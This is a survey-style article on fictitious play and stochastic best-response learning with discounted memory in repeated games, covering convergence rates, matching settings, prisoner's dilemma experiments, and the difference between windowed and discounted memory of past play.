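# Stochastic best-response learning in repeated games: discounted memory, mistakes and finite samples

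## Background: repeated play, best responses and fictitious play

Learning in games is the branch of game theory that studies how players come to choose their actions when they face the same situation many times. The older theory of equilibrium describes combinations of choices in which no player would want to change their choice if the others kept theirs. It does not explain how players reach such a combination, and they rarely reach it at once. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) describes a classroom game in which each student picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all pick 0. Real students average about 30, so a student who picks 0 loses. When the class plays again after seeing the earlier numbers, the choices drift towards 0.

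Models of stochastic best-response learning with discounted memory describe how play drifts over repeated rounds. Players keep a record of past play in which recent rounds count for more. Before each round, a player draws a few entries from the record and usually picks the action that does best against them, but occasionally picks at random. The next record depends only on the current one and on chance, so the record is a Markov process, and one can work out which states it occupies most often in the long run. These models descend from fictitious play, a procedure that George W. Brown published in 1951.

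### Games, beliefs and equilibrium

A stage game is the one-round game that the players repeat. It consists of each player's possible actions and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

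| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, such as 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails. A belief is one player's estimate of the probability of each of the opponent's actions. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff against a given belief. If the row player believes the opponent will play heads with probability q, heads earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average and tails earns 1 − 2q. Heads is the best response when q is above one half, tails is the best response when q is below one half, and the two tie when q is exactly one half.

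A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players may randomize. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability one half. If the row player showed heads more often than tails, the column player would always show tails, and then the row player would want to show tails too.

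A coordination game behaves quite differently:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against an opponent who plays A with probability q, A earns 2q on average and B earns 1 − q, so A is the best response when q exceeds 1/3. The game has three equilibria: both play A, both play B, or both play A with probability 1/3. In the mixed equilibrium each player earns 2/3 on average, less than in either pure equilibrium. The interesting problem is which equilibrium the players end up in.

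The remaining example is an unstable version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, which Aurell and Karreskog (2020), in *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic*, take from earlier work by Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins. A win gives a payoff of 1, and a loss gives −2 or −3.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | −3, 1 | 1, −3 |
| Paper | 1, −3 | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Scissors | −3, 1 | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

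Its equilibrium is rock with probability 9/32, paper 10/32 and scissors 13/32. Against that mixture rock earns (10 × (−3) + 13 × 1)/32 = −17/32, and paper and scissors earn the same, so no action is better than another. This calculation does not show whether players who learn would ever reach the mixture.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play each player assumes that the opponent draws from some fixed mixed strategy, estimates it by the opponent's past frequencies with every round weighted equally, and plays a best response to the estimate. The assumption is false, because the opponent is learning too. The record is easy to keep. If p(t) is the vector of shares after t rounds and a is the newest action, written as a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, then

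p(t+1) = p(t) + (a − p(t)) / (t+1).

Something has to settle the first move. Ozdaglar (2005), in *Learning in Games*, gives each player "false counts", a small invented past that the player adds to the real one. Suppose that in Matching Pennies the row player starts as if the column player had shown heads 1.5 times and tails once, and the column player starts as if the row player had shown heads once and tails 1.5 times. (Fractions keep ties away.)

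| Round | Row player's count of column's heads, tails | Column player's count of row's heads, tails | Row plays | Column plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 1 | 1, 1.5 | Heads | Heads |
| 2 | 2.5, 1 | 2, 1.5 | Heads | Tails |
| 3 | 2.5, 2 | 3, 1.5 | Heads | Tails |
| 4 | 2.5, 3 | 4, 1.5 | Tails | Tails |
| 5 | 2.5, 4 | 4, 2.5 | Tails | Tails |

After round 1 the column player's count tips towards heads, so the column player switches to tails. The row player's count tips towards tails after two rounds of this, and the row player switches to tails too. If the table continued, tails against tails would last through round 6, tails against heads would last four rounds, and heads against heads five, with each stretch one round longer than the last. After r stretches the players have played r(r+1)/2 rounds, but the numbers of heads and tails in each count never differ by more than about r.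 The difference therefore shrinks relative to the number of rounds, and the shares of heads and tails approach one half.

The players' choices never settle down. At round 5,050 the two players' records are 49 and 50 per cent heads, and they have just finished a hundred consecutive rounds of tails against heads. Swenson, Kar and Xavier, in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, call it weak convergence when the average approaches equilibrium but the round-by-round choices do not.

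Average play can be even more misleading in coordination games. Suppose two players each earn 1 when their actions match and 0 otherwise. Each starts with counts of 1 and √2 on the two actions, with the larger count on a different action for each player. Both then switch actions every round, so they never match and never earn anything. Their frequencies of play still converge to one half on each action, which is an equilibrium.

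This trouble comes from simultaneous choice. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had the players update in turn, and that the later literature quietly moved to simultaneous updating. In the coordination game above, if two players with no false counts choose simultaneously and open with A against B, they swap to B against A in the next round. Each then sees A in half of the record, which is above 1/3, so both play A from then on. With Brown's order, the player who moves later in the round would have matched the other straight away. The models below use simultaneous updating, as nearly all models now do.

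### Where the frequencies converge

If fictitious play settles permanently on one pair of actions, that pair is a Nash equilibrium, because each player's belief converges to the opponent's action and the player keeps best-responding to it. Ozdaglar also proves a partial converse. Once the players reach a strict equilibrium, where each action is the only best response to the other, they never leave it, because each player's new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the latest observation, and the player's current action is a best response to both. This applies to both (A, A) and (B, B).

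The guarantees for mixed equilibria depend on the type of game. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Koichi Miyasawa proved convergence for two-player games with two actions each in 1961, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved it for potential games in 1996. In a potential game, a single function of everyone's actions tracks each player's gain from switching. In the coordination game, that function is the common payoff.

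Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, recounts that Miyasawa's two-by-two result relied on a particular rule for ties, and that Monderer and Aner Sela found a two-by-two game in which convergence fails under a different rule. The result holds without Miyasawa's rule if no player gets equal payoffs from two actions against the same opposing action. Under the same condition, convergence also holds when one player has two actions and the other any number, which Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, proved geometrically for the continuous-time version.

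Beliefs therefore converge under fictitious play in Matching Pennies and the coordination game. The unstable Rock-Paper-Scissors game belongs to none of these classes, so beliefs may cycle forever, as they do in Shapley's 1964 example of a three-by-three game.

Moon's own theorem concerns whether frequencies that approach the set of equilibria also settle on one point in it. Suppose the row player earns 1 for matching on either of two actions and 0 for a mismatch, but the column player also has a third action that loses 1/4 whatever the row player does. In equilibrium the column player chooses the third action, and the row player can put any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 on the first action. Moon proves that when a player has a region of equilibrium strategies like this, all of which use every action, that player's frequencies never settle on one point of the region if they start outside it,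 whatever the rule for ties. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, so the problem does not arise there.

### How fast

Convergence in the limit is of little use if it takes too long, and what is known about its speed has changed since 2025. In zero-sum games, distance from equilibrium is usually measured by the duality gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching from their own past frequencies to a best response against the other's past frequencies. The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. In the Matching Pennies run, the imbalance is about r after r²/2 rounds, so the gap shrinks like 1/√t, and halving it takes four times as many rounds. Ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, where wins and losses are the same size, follows the same pattern with runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. After 900 rounds, the counts of the three actions are 280, 300 and 320.

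Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is at least this fast in all zero-sum games. Robinson's argument guarantees only a much slower rate. With ten actions per player, it bounds the gap at order t^(−1/18), so halving the gap could take 262,144 times as many rounds. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan showed in 2014 that convergence can be nearly as slow if an adversary breaks every tie, in a game where the row player wins 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, however, Karlin's rate holds in that game. It also holds in Matching Pennies, because adding 1 to all the row player's payoffs gives a game of the same type without changing any best response.

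Fictitious play can converge slowly even without awkward ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a ten-action game that has no ties after the opening round, yet the gap falls only as t^(−1/3). The game couples three copies of Rock-Paper-Scissors so that play passes from one to the next and undoes progress made in the others.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no single power of t bounds the gap for all zero-sum games. For every whole number n ≥ 2, they construct a game with (n+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/n). Eleven actions give the cube root, twenty the fourth root and seventy-six the eighth, at which halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. Each larger game contains the previous one and adds "reset" actions, which send play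 back through long stretches of the old path at a higher level of accumulated payoff. The proof is formalised in Lean, so a computer can check every step. It is still unknown which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate, and whether the slowdown can be as severe as Robinson's bound allows.

The slow convergence seems to come from the discrete time steps. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, which surveys variants and proposes a new one, finds that the gap shrinks much faster in continuous time, to order 1/T after time T.

 

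In potential games, convergence can be exponentially slow in the worst case, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes.

### Three changes to fictitious play

Even where it converges, fictitious play is an awkward description of people because its steps shrink as play goes on. The hundredth round moves the record about a hundredth of the way towards the newest action, and the ten-thousandth barely moves it. Aurell and Karreskog object that the starting point then matters a great deal in practice, and that any cycle takes longer and longer to complete, as the stretches in Matching Pennies did. Giving recent rounds more weight keeps the steps the same size.

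Fictitious play also makes deterministic choices. Except when actions tie, the record determines the next action, so an opponent who knew the rule could predict it. Stochastic fictitious play keeps the equally weighted record but makes choices probabilistic, through random payoff shocks or a smoothed response, so that play itself can converge, not only its average.

Finally, each player responds to the whole record of past play, which is a demanding assumption. In Aurell and Karreskog's example, a house buyer knows about some earlier sales in the area but is unlikely to know about all of them.

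Their model, the recency-weighted sampling process, departs from fictitious play on all of these points. It has a memory factor β between 0 and 1, a sample size k and a tremble probability ε, and each round runs as follows:

1. Sample: each player draws k of the opponent's past plays from the record, with recent plays more likely to come up.
2. Best-respond: the player treats the sample as the opponent's mixed strategy and picks a best response to it, choosing evenly among ties.
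3. Perhaps tremble: with probability ε the player instead picks an action at random, each equally likely.
4. Update the record: the shares move a fraction 1 − β of the way towards the actions just played.

These four steps reduce to fictitious play when k is very large, there are no trembles, and the step size is 1/(t+1) instead of 1 − β.

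## Deciding who plays whom and how far ahead they look

The steps of the recency-weighted sampling process are the same whether two people face each other every round or strangers each play once and leave. The choice between these settings determines whether a player has any reason to think about later rounds.

Aurell and Karreskog assume that players are strangers. Each round, one person is drawn at random from each of two populations, one for each role, and the populations are so large that nobody ever plays twice. The two newcomers sample from a public record of past play, act once, and add their actions to the record. The set-up comes from H. Peyton Young's 1993 model of how conventions form. It fits the house buyer, who may never have bid in exactly this situation before. Such players are myopic, meaning that they maximise this round's payoff and ignore later rounds, but this needs no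 special assumption because they never play again. The memory factor β then describes which entries a newcomer is likely to come across, not how players forget.

When the same two people play each other every round, β and the sample size k describe each person's memory. Myopia is also a strong assumption in this setting, because a player's action today changes what the opponent will believe tomorrow.

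Laboratory experiments often use something in between. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes anonymous random matching, in which everyone plays every round against a random partner and learns only what happened in their own match. A player is unlikely to meet the same partner again soon, or even to meet someone who has since played that partner. If the population is large enough relative to how much players care about the future, giving up money now to influence a partner's later choices is not worthwhile.

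| Who meets | What a player sees | Why the player might ignore the future |
|---|---|---|
| The same two people every round | Every past round | No built-in reason |
| Random partners, over many rounds | Their own matches | The partner will probably not be back soon |
| New people every round | A sample of a shared record | They never play again |

Mixed strategies are also more plausible in a population, because no individual has to randomise. A player may expect heads with probability 0.6 because 60 per cent of the people they could meet always show heads.

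Even in a fixed pair, a player could behave myopically because of a mistaken belief. Even a patient player has no reason to try to influence the opponent's future actions if they think the opponent draws every action from one fixed mixture, as in fictitious play. Fudenberg and Levine think this belief is a reasonable first hypothesis, but they do not expect people to keep it when it obviously fails.

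Fudenberg and Levine ask whether a learning rule has a simple and fairly obvious superior alternative. A myopic rule sometimes does when the same two players keep meeting. They do not generally call a rule implausible just because a cleverer player could do better against it. If every player's rule had to be the best reply to everyone else's, the theory would have to start from an equilibrium of a larger game to explain how people reach equilibrium in a smaller one.

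### Weight on the past and weight on the future

Discounting can refer to two different numbers. The memory factor β sets the weight on old observations, and the discount factor δ sets the weight on future payoffs. A payoff of 1 next round is worth δ now, and a payoff of 1 in ten rounds is worth δ¹⁰. If both factors are 0.9, a player gives an observation ten rounds older than the newest one about 35 per cent of the newest one's weight, and values a payoff ten rounds away at about 35 per cent of the same payoff today.

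How much players remember is independent of how much they value future payoffs. In fictitious play, players remember every past round but ignore future payoffs, and a patient player can have a short memory. In experiments, the discount factor δ is usually the probability that the game continues for another round, since a payoff that may never arrive is worth proportionally less.

### Teaching a myopic learner

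In the following game the row player is patient and the column player is a myopic learner.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player one more than Up whatever the column player does, so a myopic row player always chooses it. The column player's best response to Down is Left, so the only equilibrium is (Down, Left), which gives the row player 2 a round. But if Up makes up a share u of the column player's record, the column player expects 2u from Right and 1 − u from Left, and switches to Right once u passes 1/3.

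Suppose the record contains only Down, β is 0.9, and the column player best-responds to the whole record without trembling. After n rounds of Up, u is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 1/3 after four rounds, when it reaches 0.344. The row player therefore earns 1 instead of 2 for four rounds and 3 instead of 2 in every later round. This sacrifice is worthwhile if δ⁴ is more than one half, or δ is above about 0.84.

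The row player can do better still by playing Up a fifth time and then alternating Down and Up. The fifth Up raises the share to 0.41, which is high enough that it never falls back to 1/3 during the alternation, so the column player keeps choosing Right. The row player then averages 3.5 a round and the column player averages 1. A column player who noticed the alternation could answer each action correctly and average 1.5. With this plan, teaching benefits the row player for any δ above about 0.80.

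A longer memory protects the learner by making it slower to teach. With β at 0.99, teaching takes 41 rounds, and teaching by playing Up forever requires a δ above 0.98. Teaching a fictitious player who has seen a hundred rounds of Down takes 51 rounds.

Random matching protects the learner much more. If the same patient player joins a population with twenty column players, each with a private record, while everyone else keeps playing Down, one encounter raises the share of Up in a partner's record to 0.1, and the share then decays. The quickest way to push it past 1/3 is to meet the same partner four times in a row. After a first meeting, the chance that the next three are with that partner is 1 in 8,000.

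A shared record gives no such protection if players can return. Each play of Up shifts the beliefs of everyone who later consults the record, so a patient player who acted often could teach the whole population. Aurell and Karreskog's model rules this out by having each player play only once.

A player can still influence others when records are private. Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal-Experience*, adds one rational player to a large population of people who learn from their own matches, much as in fictitious play. The rational player sometimes gains by not being myopic, because a change in one partner's behaviour can spread to others by contagion. This seems likely in the coordination game with payoffs of 2 and 1, since a partner persuaded to play A will then play A against others.

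### Learning about whole strategies

A fixed pair can also use threats, which myopic learning about single actions cannot represent. The prisoner's dilemma makes the problem plain:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R, R | 12, 50 |
| Defect | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

R lies between 25 and 50, so defecting is the best response to every belief about the other player's next action. Under the recency-weighted sampling process, players therefore defect in every round except when they tremble. People in repeated games often cooperate, partly because they expect defection to bring retaliation.

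The simplest threat is grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Against it, permanent cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ), while defecting is worth 50 now and 25 in every later round. Cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least (50 − R)/25, which is 0.72 when R is 32, 0.40 when R is 40 and 0.08 when R is 48.

One can keep the belief-learning machinery and change what the players learn about. Each "action" becomes a strategy for an entire repeated game, and each observation is one whole match with one partner. Take two strategies, always defect and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. With R at 40 and δ at 3/4, the expected payoffs for a match are these:

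| | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 160, 160 | 87, 125 |
| Always defect | 125, 87 | 100, 100 |

The dilemma has become a coordination game. Tit-for-tat is the best response if the player believes that more than 13/48 of partners, about 27 per cent, use it. The learner looks ahead within a match and is myopic only between matches, which is easy to justify if partners change.

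The weak point is that players do not observe each other's strategies. Two people who both cooperate throughout could each be following grim trigger or tit-for-tat, and their moves would not show which. If the only strategies allowed are tit-for-tat and always defect, the opening move reveals which one a player is using, and this is a large part of the appeal of so short a list.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used these two strategies to model an experiment with 266 New York University undergraduates. The experiment had six treatments, combining three values of R with continuation probabilities of 1/2 and 3/4, and ran three sessions of each. Subjects played between 23 and 77 repeated games, enough to show learning, and were randomly rematched after each one.

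Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated the share of experienced subjects using each of six candidate strategies in the later matches. Always defect and tit-for-tat together accounted for 80 per cent of the data. In the table, "belief needed" is the share of partners using tit-for-tat above which tit-for-tat is the best response.

| δ | R | Belief needed | Cooperation in opening rounds | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
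|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | None suffices | 10% | 92% | 8% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 19% | 78% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 39% | 53% | 38% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 26% | 65% | 35% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 61% | 11% | 33% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 85% | 0% | 56% |

Subjects generally cooperated more where the belief needed was lower, although they cooperated slightly more in the treatment needing 0.81 than in the one needing 0.72. In all six treatments, they were also more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, as a belief learner would be.

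In the learning model, a subject keeps a tally for each of two strategies. After each match, both tallies shrink by the memory factor, and the tally for the strategy the partner appeared to use rises by one. The subject's belief that a partner will use a strategy is that strategy's share of the total. The subject then chooses a noisy best response to these beliefs, and the noise can fall with experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted the model separately to each subject, except the fifth of subjects who always opened the same way. They then simulated 1,000 sessions of 14 people per treatment, with the excluded subjects added back.

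Average cooperation in the simulations came within about 5 percentage points of the real figures. This is a good fit, but the test was easy because every simulated subject had parameters estimated from a real subject in the same treatment. In simulations of 1,000 matches with R at 48, cooperation became almost complete when δ was 3/4 but stayed around 40 per cent when δ was 1/2.

In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) collected data from 161 sessions in 17 papers, with 2,612 participants and 232,298 choices. They predicted each session's cooperation rate using models estimated on other sessions. The predictions used the session's payoffs, continuation probability and match lengths, but no data on its participants' behaviour.

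The preferred model has six parameters and does not include players' beliefs. The chance that a player cooperates in the first round of a match depends on the game and on how much the player earned in earlier matches after opening with cooperation and after opening with defection. From the second round on, behaviour depends only on the previous round. In the estimates, players almost always keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, almost always keep defecting after mutual defection, and cooperate about 35 per cent of the time after one player cooperated and the other defected.

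Experience strongly affects cooperation. In one example, a player has a 43 per cent chance of cooperating in the first match. After five rounds of mutual cooperation, the chance of cooperating in the next match rises to 66 per cent. If the player instead defects against a cooperator and both then defect for four rounds, it falls to 31 per cent.

The table below gives each method's root mean squared error. The "risk gap" is δ minus the value of δ at which grim trigger and always defect earn the same against a partner equally likely to use either.

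| Method | Typical miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The same prediction for every session | 22.7 |
| Belief learning over tit-for-tat and always defect, with errors | 13.8 |
| A straight line in the risk gap | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning over three pure strategies, with errors | 13.2 |
| The best machine-learning method | 12.0 |
| Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model | 11.7 |

So belief learning over two strategies predicts no better than one well-chosen summary of the game. This version also had to use one set of parameters for everyone, because Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder extended the Dal Bó–Fréchette model to cover all treatments. Replacing beliefs with reinforcement improves prediction by about half a point, and the model that also drops pure strategies improves it more. The problem seems to be more the short list of rigid strategies than the idea that people learn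 from past partners.

The preferred model also predicted best for kinds of game that were not used to estimate it. When the researchers held out all sessions in one range of the risk gap and estimated on the rest, its typical error was 13.3 points, compared with 15.3 for the best machine-learning method.

Population size matters for a reason unrelated to teaching. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated 10,000 matches for the treatment with δ = 1/2 and R = 48. With 14 people per session, final cooperation ranged from 0 to 79 per cent in the middle 90 per cent of runs. With 100 people, the range was 15 to 64 per cent. In small groups, a few lucky or unlucky early matches can push everyone towards or away from cooperation, so an experiment with three sessions per treatment may give a poor estimate of the average.

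In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) measured beliefs directly by asking subjects what they expected their partner to do in two versions of the prisoner's dilemma. One lasted exactly eight rounds, and the other continued after each round with probability 7/8. Beliefs were accurate on the whole, though too pessimistic early in the open-ended game and too optimistic late in the eight-round one. Subjects with the same belief about their partner's next action chose differently in the two games. Myopic players would not do this, because the payoffs in a single round do not depend on how many rounds are left.

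In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues compared learning algorithms with human subjects in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that largely the same factors raised cooperation in both. However, the algorithms tended to use different strategies, and they cooperated less than people when cooperation was very risky or not in a player's interest.

### Looking a few moves ahead

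A player may plan only a few moves ahead. Jehiel (1998), in *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria*, models two players who take turns to move, with each action lasting two periods. Before moving, a player forecasts the next n moves for each action they might take, and picks the action with the best discounted payoff over that horizon. A player with n = 0 is myopic, and one with infinite n is the fully far-sighted player of standard theory.

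A little foresight can matter in a coordination game that pays 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B. Suppose both players are playing B and one of them is myopic, so that player will copy whatever the other does.

- With n = 0, moving to A earns 0 instead of 1, so the player stays.
- With n = 1, moving earns 0 + 2δ and staying earns 1 + δ. Moving would need a δ above 1, so the player still stays.
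- With n = 2, the player also counts their own next move. Moving to A and remaining there earns 2δ + 2δ², against 1 + δ + δ² for remaining at B. Moving is better for any δ above about 0.62.

A player who looks two moves ahead can lead a myopic opponent out of the worse equilibrium without planning over an infinite horizon.

Jehiel asks how players come to make correct forecasts. Each player starts with a finite set of forecasting rules, ranked by plausibility. The set must include all repeating patterns up to a certain length. A rule drops in the ranking when the observed moves contradict it. Players usually act on the most plausible rule, but with a small probability ε they tremble. As ε goes to zero, play almost surely ends up in a limited forecast equilibrium, where each player chooses optimally over their own horizon and forecasts correctly, even about the consequences of actions they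 do not take.

Trembles are essential to that last part. Without them, a player could wrongly believe forever that some untried action would end badly. A single tremble is enough to expose such a mistake, but overturning correct forecasts takes several trembles close together, so correct forecasts are much more stable when trembles are rare.

Jehiel's players learn about each other in a fixed pair, the case where myopia is hardest to defend. But each player must track a large collection of rules, and the theorem covers only two players moving in turn. Aurell and Karreskog's players need only k entries and a payoff table.

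### When players hold different information

When players are matched at random and keep private records, two people in the same role will have seen different things. Most analyses of stochastic fictitious play have ignored this and given everyone in a role the same belief. *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play* (Fudenberg and Takahashi, 2011) examines whether this simplification is justified.

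They give an example where it is not. An even number of people pair up at random each round, and each chooses A or B. Each wants to choose the opposite of their partner's action and responds only to what they saw in the last round. If everyone sees the results of all matches, the whole population swings between all A and all B. If each person sees only their own partner's action and ten people play A, then exactly ten people see A and play B next. The population swings between ten playing A and ten playing B, and the differences in belief never go away.

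Fudenberg and Takahashi show that, with the long memory of stochastic fictitious play, beliefs within the population converge to one another and long-run behaviour matches that of a model with one representative player per role. This holds even when some people play more often than others, provided the matching rule stays the same over time. In a single population of M people, M must be large enough relative to how sharply people respond to a change in belief, because nobody plays against themselves and so the mix of opponents that two people face can differ by up to 1/(M − 1).

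Starting beliefs can affect which action everyone eventually plays. In simulations of a coordination game, when a majority began by playing A, everyone usually ended up playing A. But if the minority expecting B held their initial beliefs much more firmly, everyone was very likely to end up playing B. The minority's influence was stronger when players saw only their own matches.

The convergence proof depends on steps that shrink as the record grows, but discounted memory keeps the steps the same size. Suppose opponents play each of two actions half the time, independently from round to round, and β is 0.9. Each player's private estimate of an action's share fluctuates around one half with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points for as long as play lasts, and two players' estimates fluctuate separately. Aurell and Karreskog's shared record removes this source of disagreement, since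 β acts on one record that everyone uses. Players still disagree because each draws only k entries, and a larger k reduces that disagreement.

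## Choosing how past play is weighted

Discounting is one of several ways to weight past rounds when forming a belief. Fictitious play gives every round the same weight. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, let players sample only from the last m rounds. The recency-weighted sampling process keeps every round and multiplies its weight by β each period. The choice affects how noisy beliefs are and how much a simulation has to store. It can also make play cycle for reasons largely unrelated to the game.

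In the table, p is again the vector of shares in the record, a is the newest play, and the newest round has age 0.

| Rule | Weight on a round of age j | Change in p when a arrives | What to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/t after t rounds | (a − p)/(t + 1) | p and the round number t |
| Window | 1/m if j is below m, otherwise 0 | (a − the play that drops out)/m | The last m plays, in order |
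| Discounting | (1 − β)βʲ | (1 − β)(a − p) | p |

### The discounting recursion

Let a(t) be the play in round t and p(t) the record after it. By definition

p(t) = (1 − β)[a(t) + βa(t−1) + β²a(t−2) + …].

The factor 1 − β makes the weights add up to 1, because 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β). One round later, every old play is one period older and a new one sits at the front:

p(t+1) = (1 − β)a(t+1) + β(1 − β)[a(t) + βa(t−1) + …] = βp(t) + (1 − β)a(t+1).

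The second term in the middle expression is β times the old record, so the record can be updated without the old plays. If heads has a share of 0.60 and β is 0.9, another heads raises the share to 0.64 and a tails lowers it to 0.54, whatever sequence of plays produced the 0.60.

A player who draws k plays from the record gets heads with probability p, here 0.60, on each draw, so p determines the probability of every sample and therefore of every action. Each possible action leads to a known new p, so p can serve as the state of a Markov process.

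With a window, the share of heads is not enough to determine the next state. In a window of three rounds, the histories heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads both contain two heads, so players respond to them in the same way. If the next play is tails, the first history becomes heads-tails-tails, with one heads, and the second becomes heads-heads-tails, with two. The state must therefore be the whole ordered list, as Bokrantz (2010) notes in a short account of Young's model in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*. In Matching Pennies each round has four possible outcomes, so a window of nine rounds has 4⁹ = 262,144 states, and the number of states for a window of 1,000 rounds has 603 digits. The discounted process needs only two numbers, one share of heads per player.

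However, those two numbers vary continuously, so Aurell and Karreskog could not use the standard theory of Markov chains with finitely many states, as Young could, and had to prove the corresponding results again.

### Half-life and effective sample

A memory factor of 0.999 is hard to picture, so it helps to convert β into a number of rounds. The half-life is the age at which a round's weight has fallen by half. Setting βʰ = 1/2 gives

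h = ln(1/2)/ln β,

which is 6.6 rounds at β = 0.9 and 693 at β = 0.999. The newest h rounds also hold half of the total weight.

The effective number of observations measures how noisy the record is. Suppose an opponent plays heads with a fixed probability q, independently each round. One play has variance q(1 − q), and a weighted average of independent plays has that variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. For discounted weights this sum is

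(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β)²/(1 − β²) = (1 − β)/(1 + β).

An equally weighted average of n plays divides the variance by n, so the discounted record is as noisy as an equally weighted average of (1 + β)/(1 − β) plays.

| β | Half-life, in rounds | Effective observations | Standard deviation of the recorded share of heads, for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 9 | 17 points |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 19 | 11 points |
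| 0.99 | 69 | 199 | 3.5 points |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,999 | 1.1 points |

Some authors instead use 1/(1 − β), which is about half as large. This is the total weight of the record when the newest round has weight 1. *QueryMarket* (2026), a paper on buying data for forecasting models, calls it the effective memory size. Both conventions are sound, but "a memory of 1,000 rounds" in a paper could refer to either.

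A window of m = (1 + β)/(1 − β) rounds also matches a discounted record in average age, because the average age of a play is (m − 1)/2 in the window and β/(1 − β) in the discounted record. So a window of nine rounds and a β of 0.8 produce records that are equally noisy and, on average, equally old.

### The window's artificial cycle

Even so, the two rules can behave very differently. Aurell and Karreskog illustrate this with Matching Pennies. Both players best-respond to a full window of nine rounds and make no mistakes. In the starting window, both players showed heads four times, then tails five times.

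The row player sees five tails out of nine and plays tails, while the column player sees the same count and plays heads. For the next four rounds, the column player's new heads replace old heads in the window, so the row player's count does not change. In the fifth round, a tails drops out and heads becomes the majority. The table shows play from there, with each window written from oldest to newest.

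| Rounds | Row plays | Column plays | Row's window afterwards | Column's window afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Tails | Heads | TTTTTTTTT | TTTTHHHHH |
| 6–10 | Heads | Heads | TTTTHHHHH | HHHHHHHHH |
| 11–15 | Heads | Tails | HHHHHHHHH | HHHHTTTTT |
| 16–20 | Tails | Tails | HHHHTTTTT | TTTTTTTTT |

Rounds 21 to 25 repeat rounds 1 to 5, and play cycles forever. Each player's record swings between no heads and all heads, although in the only equilibrium each plays heads with probability one half. A longer window does not help, because for any odd m the same pattern takes 2(m + 1) rounds and swings just as widely.

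Discounting does not remove cycles entirely when players respond to the whole record. With β = 0.8, play that starts from the same nine rounds, with an even record before them, settles into an eight-round cycle in which the share of heads moves between 29 and 71 per cent. A longer memory narrows the swings under discounting. At β = 0.99 the widest cycle of this shape runs from 43 to 57 per cent, whereas with the matching window of 199 rounds the share still swings from 0 to 100 per cent, over 400 rounds.

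Aurell and Karreskog also simulated 10,000 rounds with samples of 20 plays and a 5 per cent tremble probability. With a window of 1,000 rounds, play started at the equilibrium and then swung around it. With discounted memory and β at 0.999, play started with both players' records containing only the same single action, and it did not cycle in this way. Measured by effective sample size, the discounted memory was about twice as long as the window, but that does not explain the difference, because lengthening a window slows the swings without narrowing them.

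A window can also keep players from coordinating when they want to. Bokrantz gives a game in which two players each choose whether to yield, and both get nothing if they choose alike. If both respond to the full window, and the window starts with m rounds of failed coordination, they choose alike forever. Sampling only part of the window breaks the symmetry, because the two players then see different plays.

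Windows also cause practical problems outside game theory. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) lists the memory needed to store the window, the difficulty of choosing its length, and the risk that predictions will change suddenly.

### The initial record

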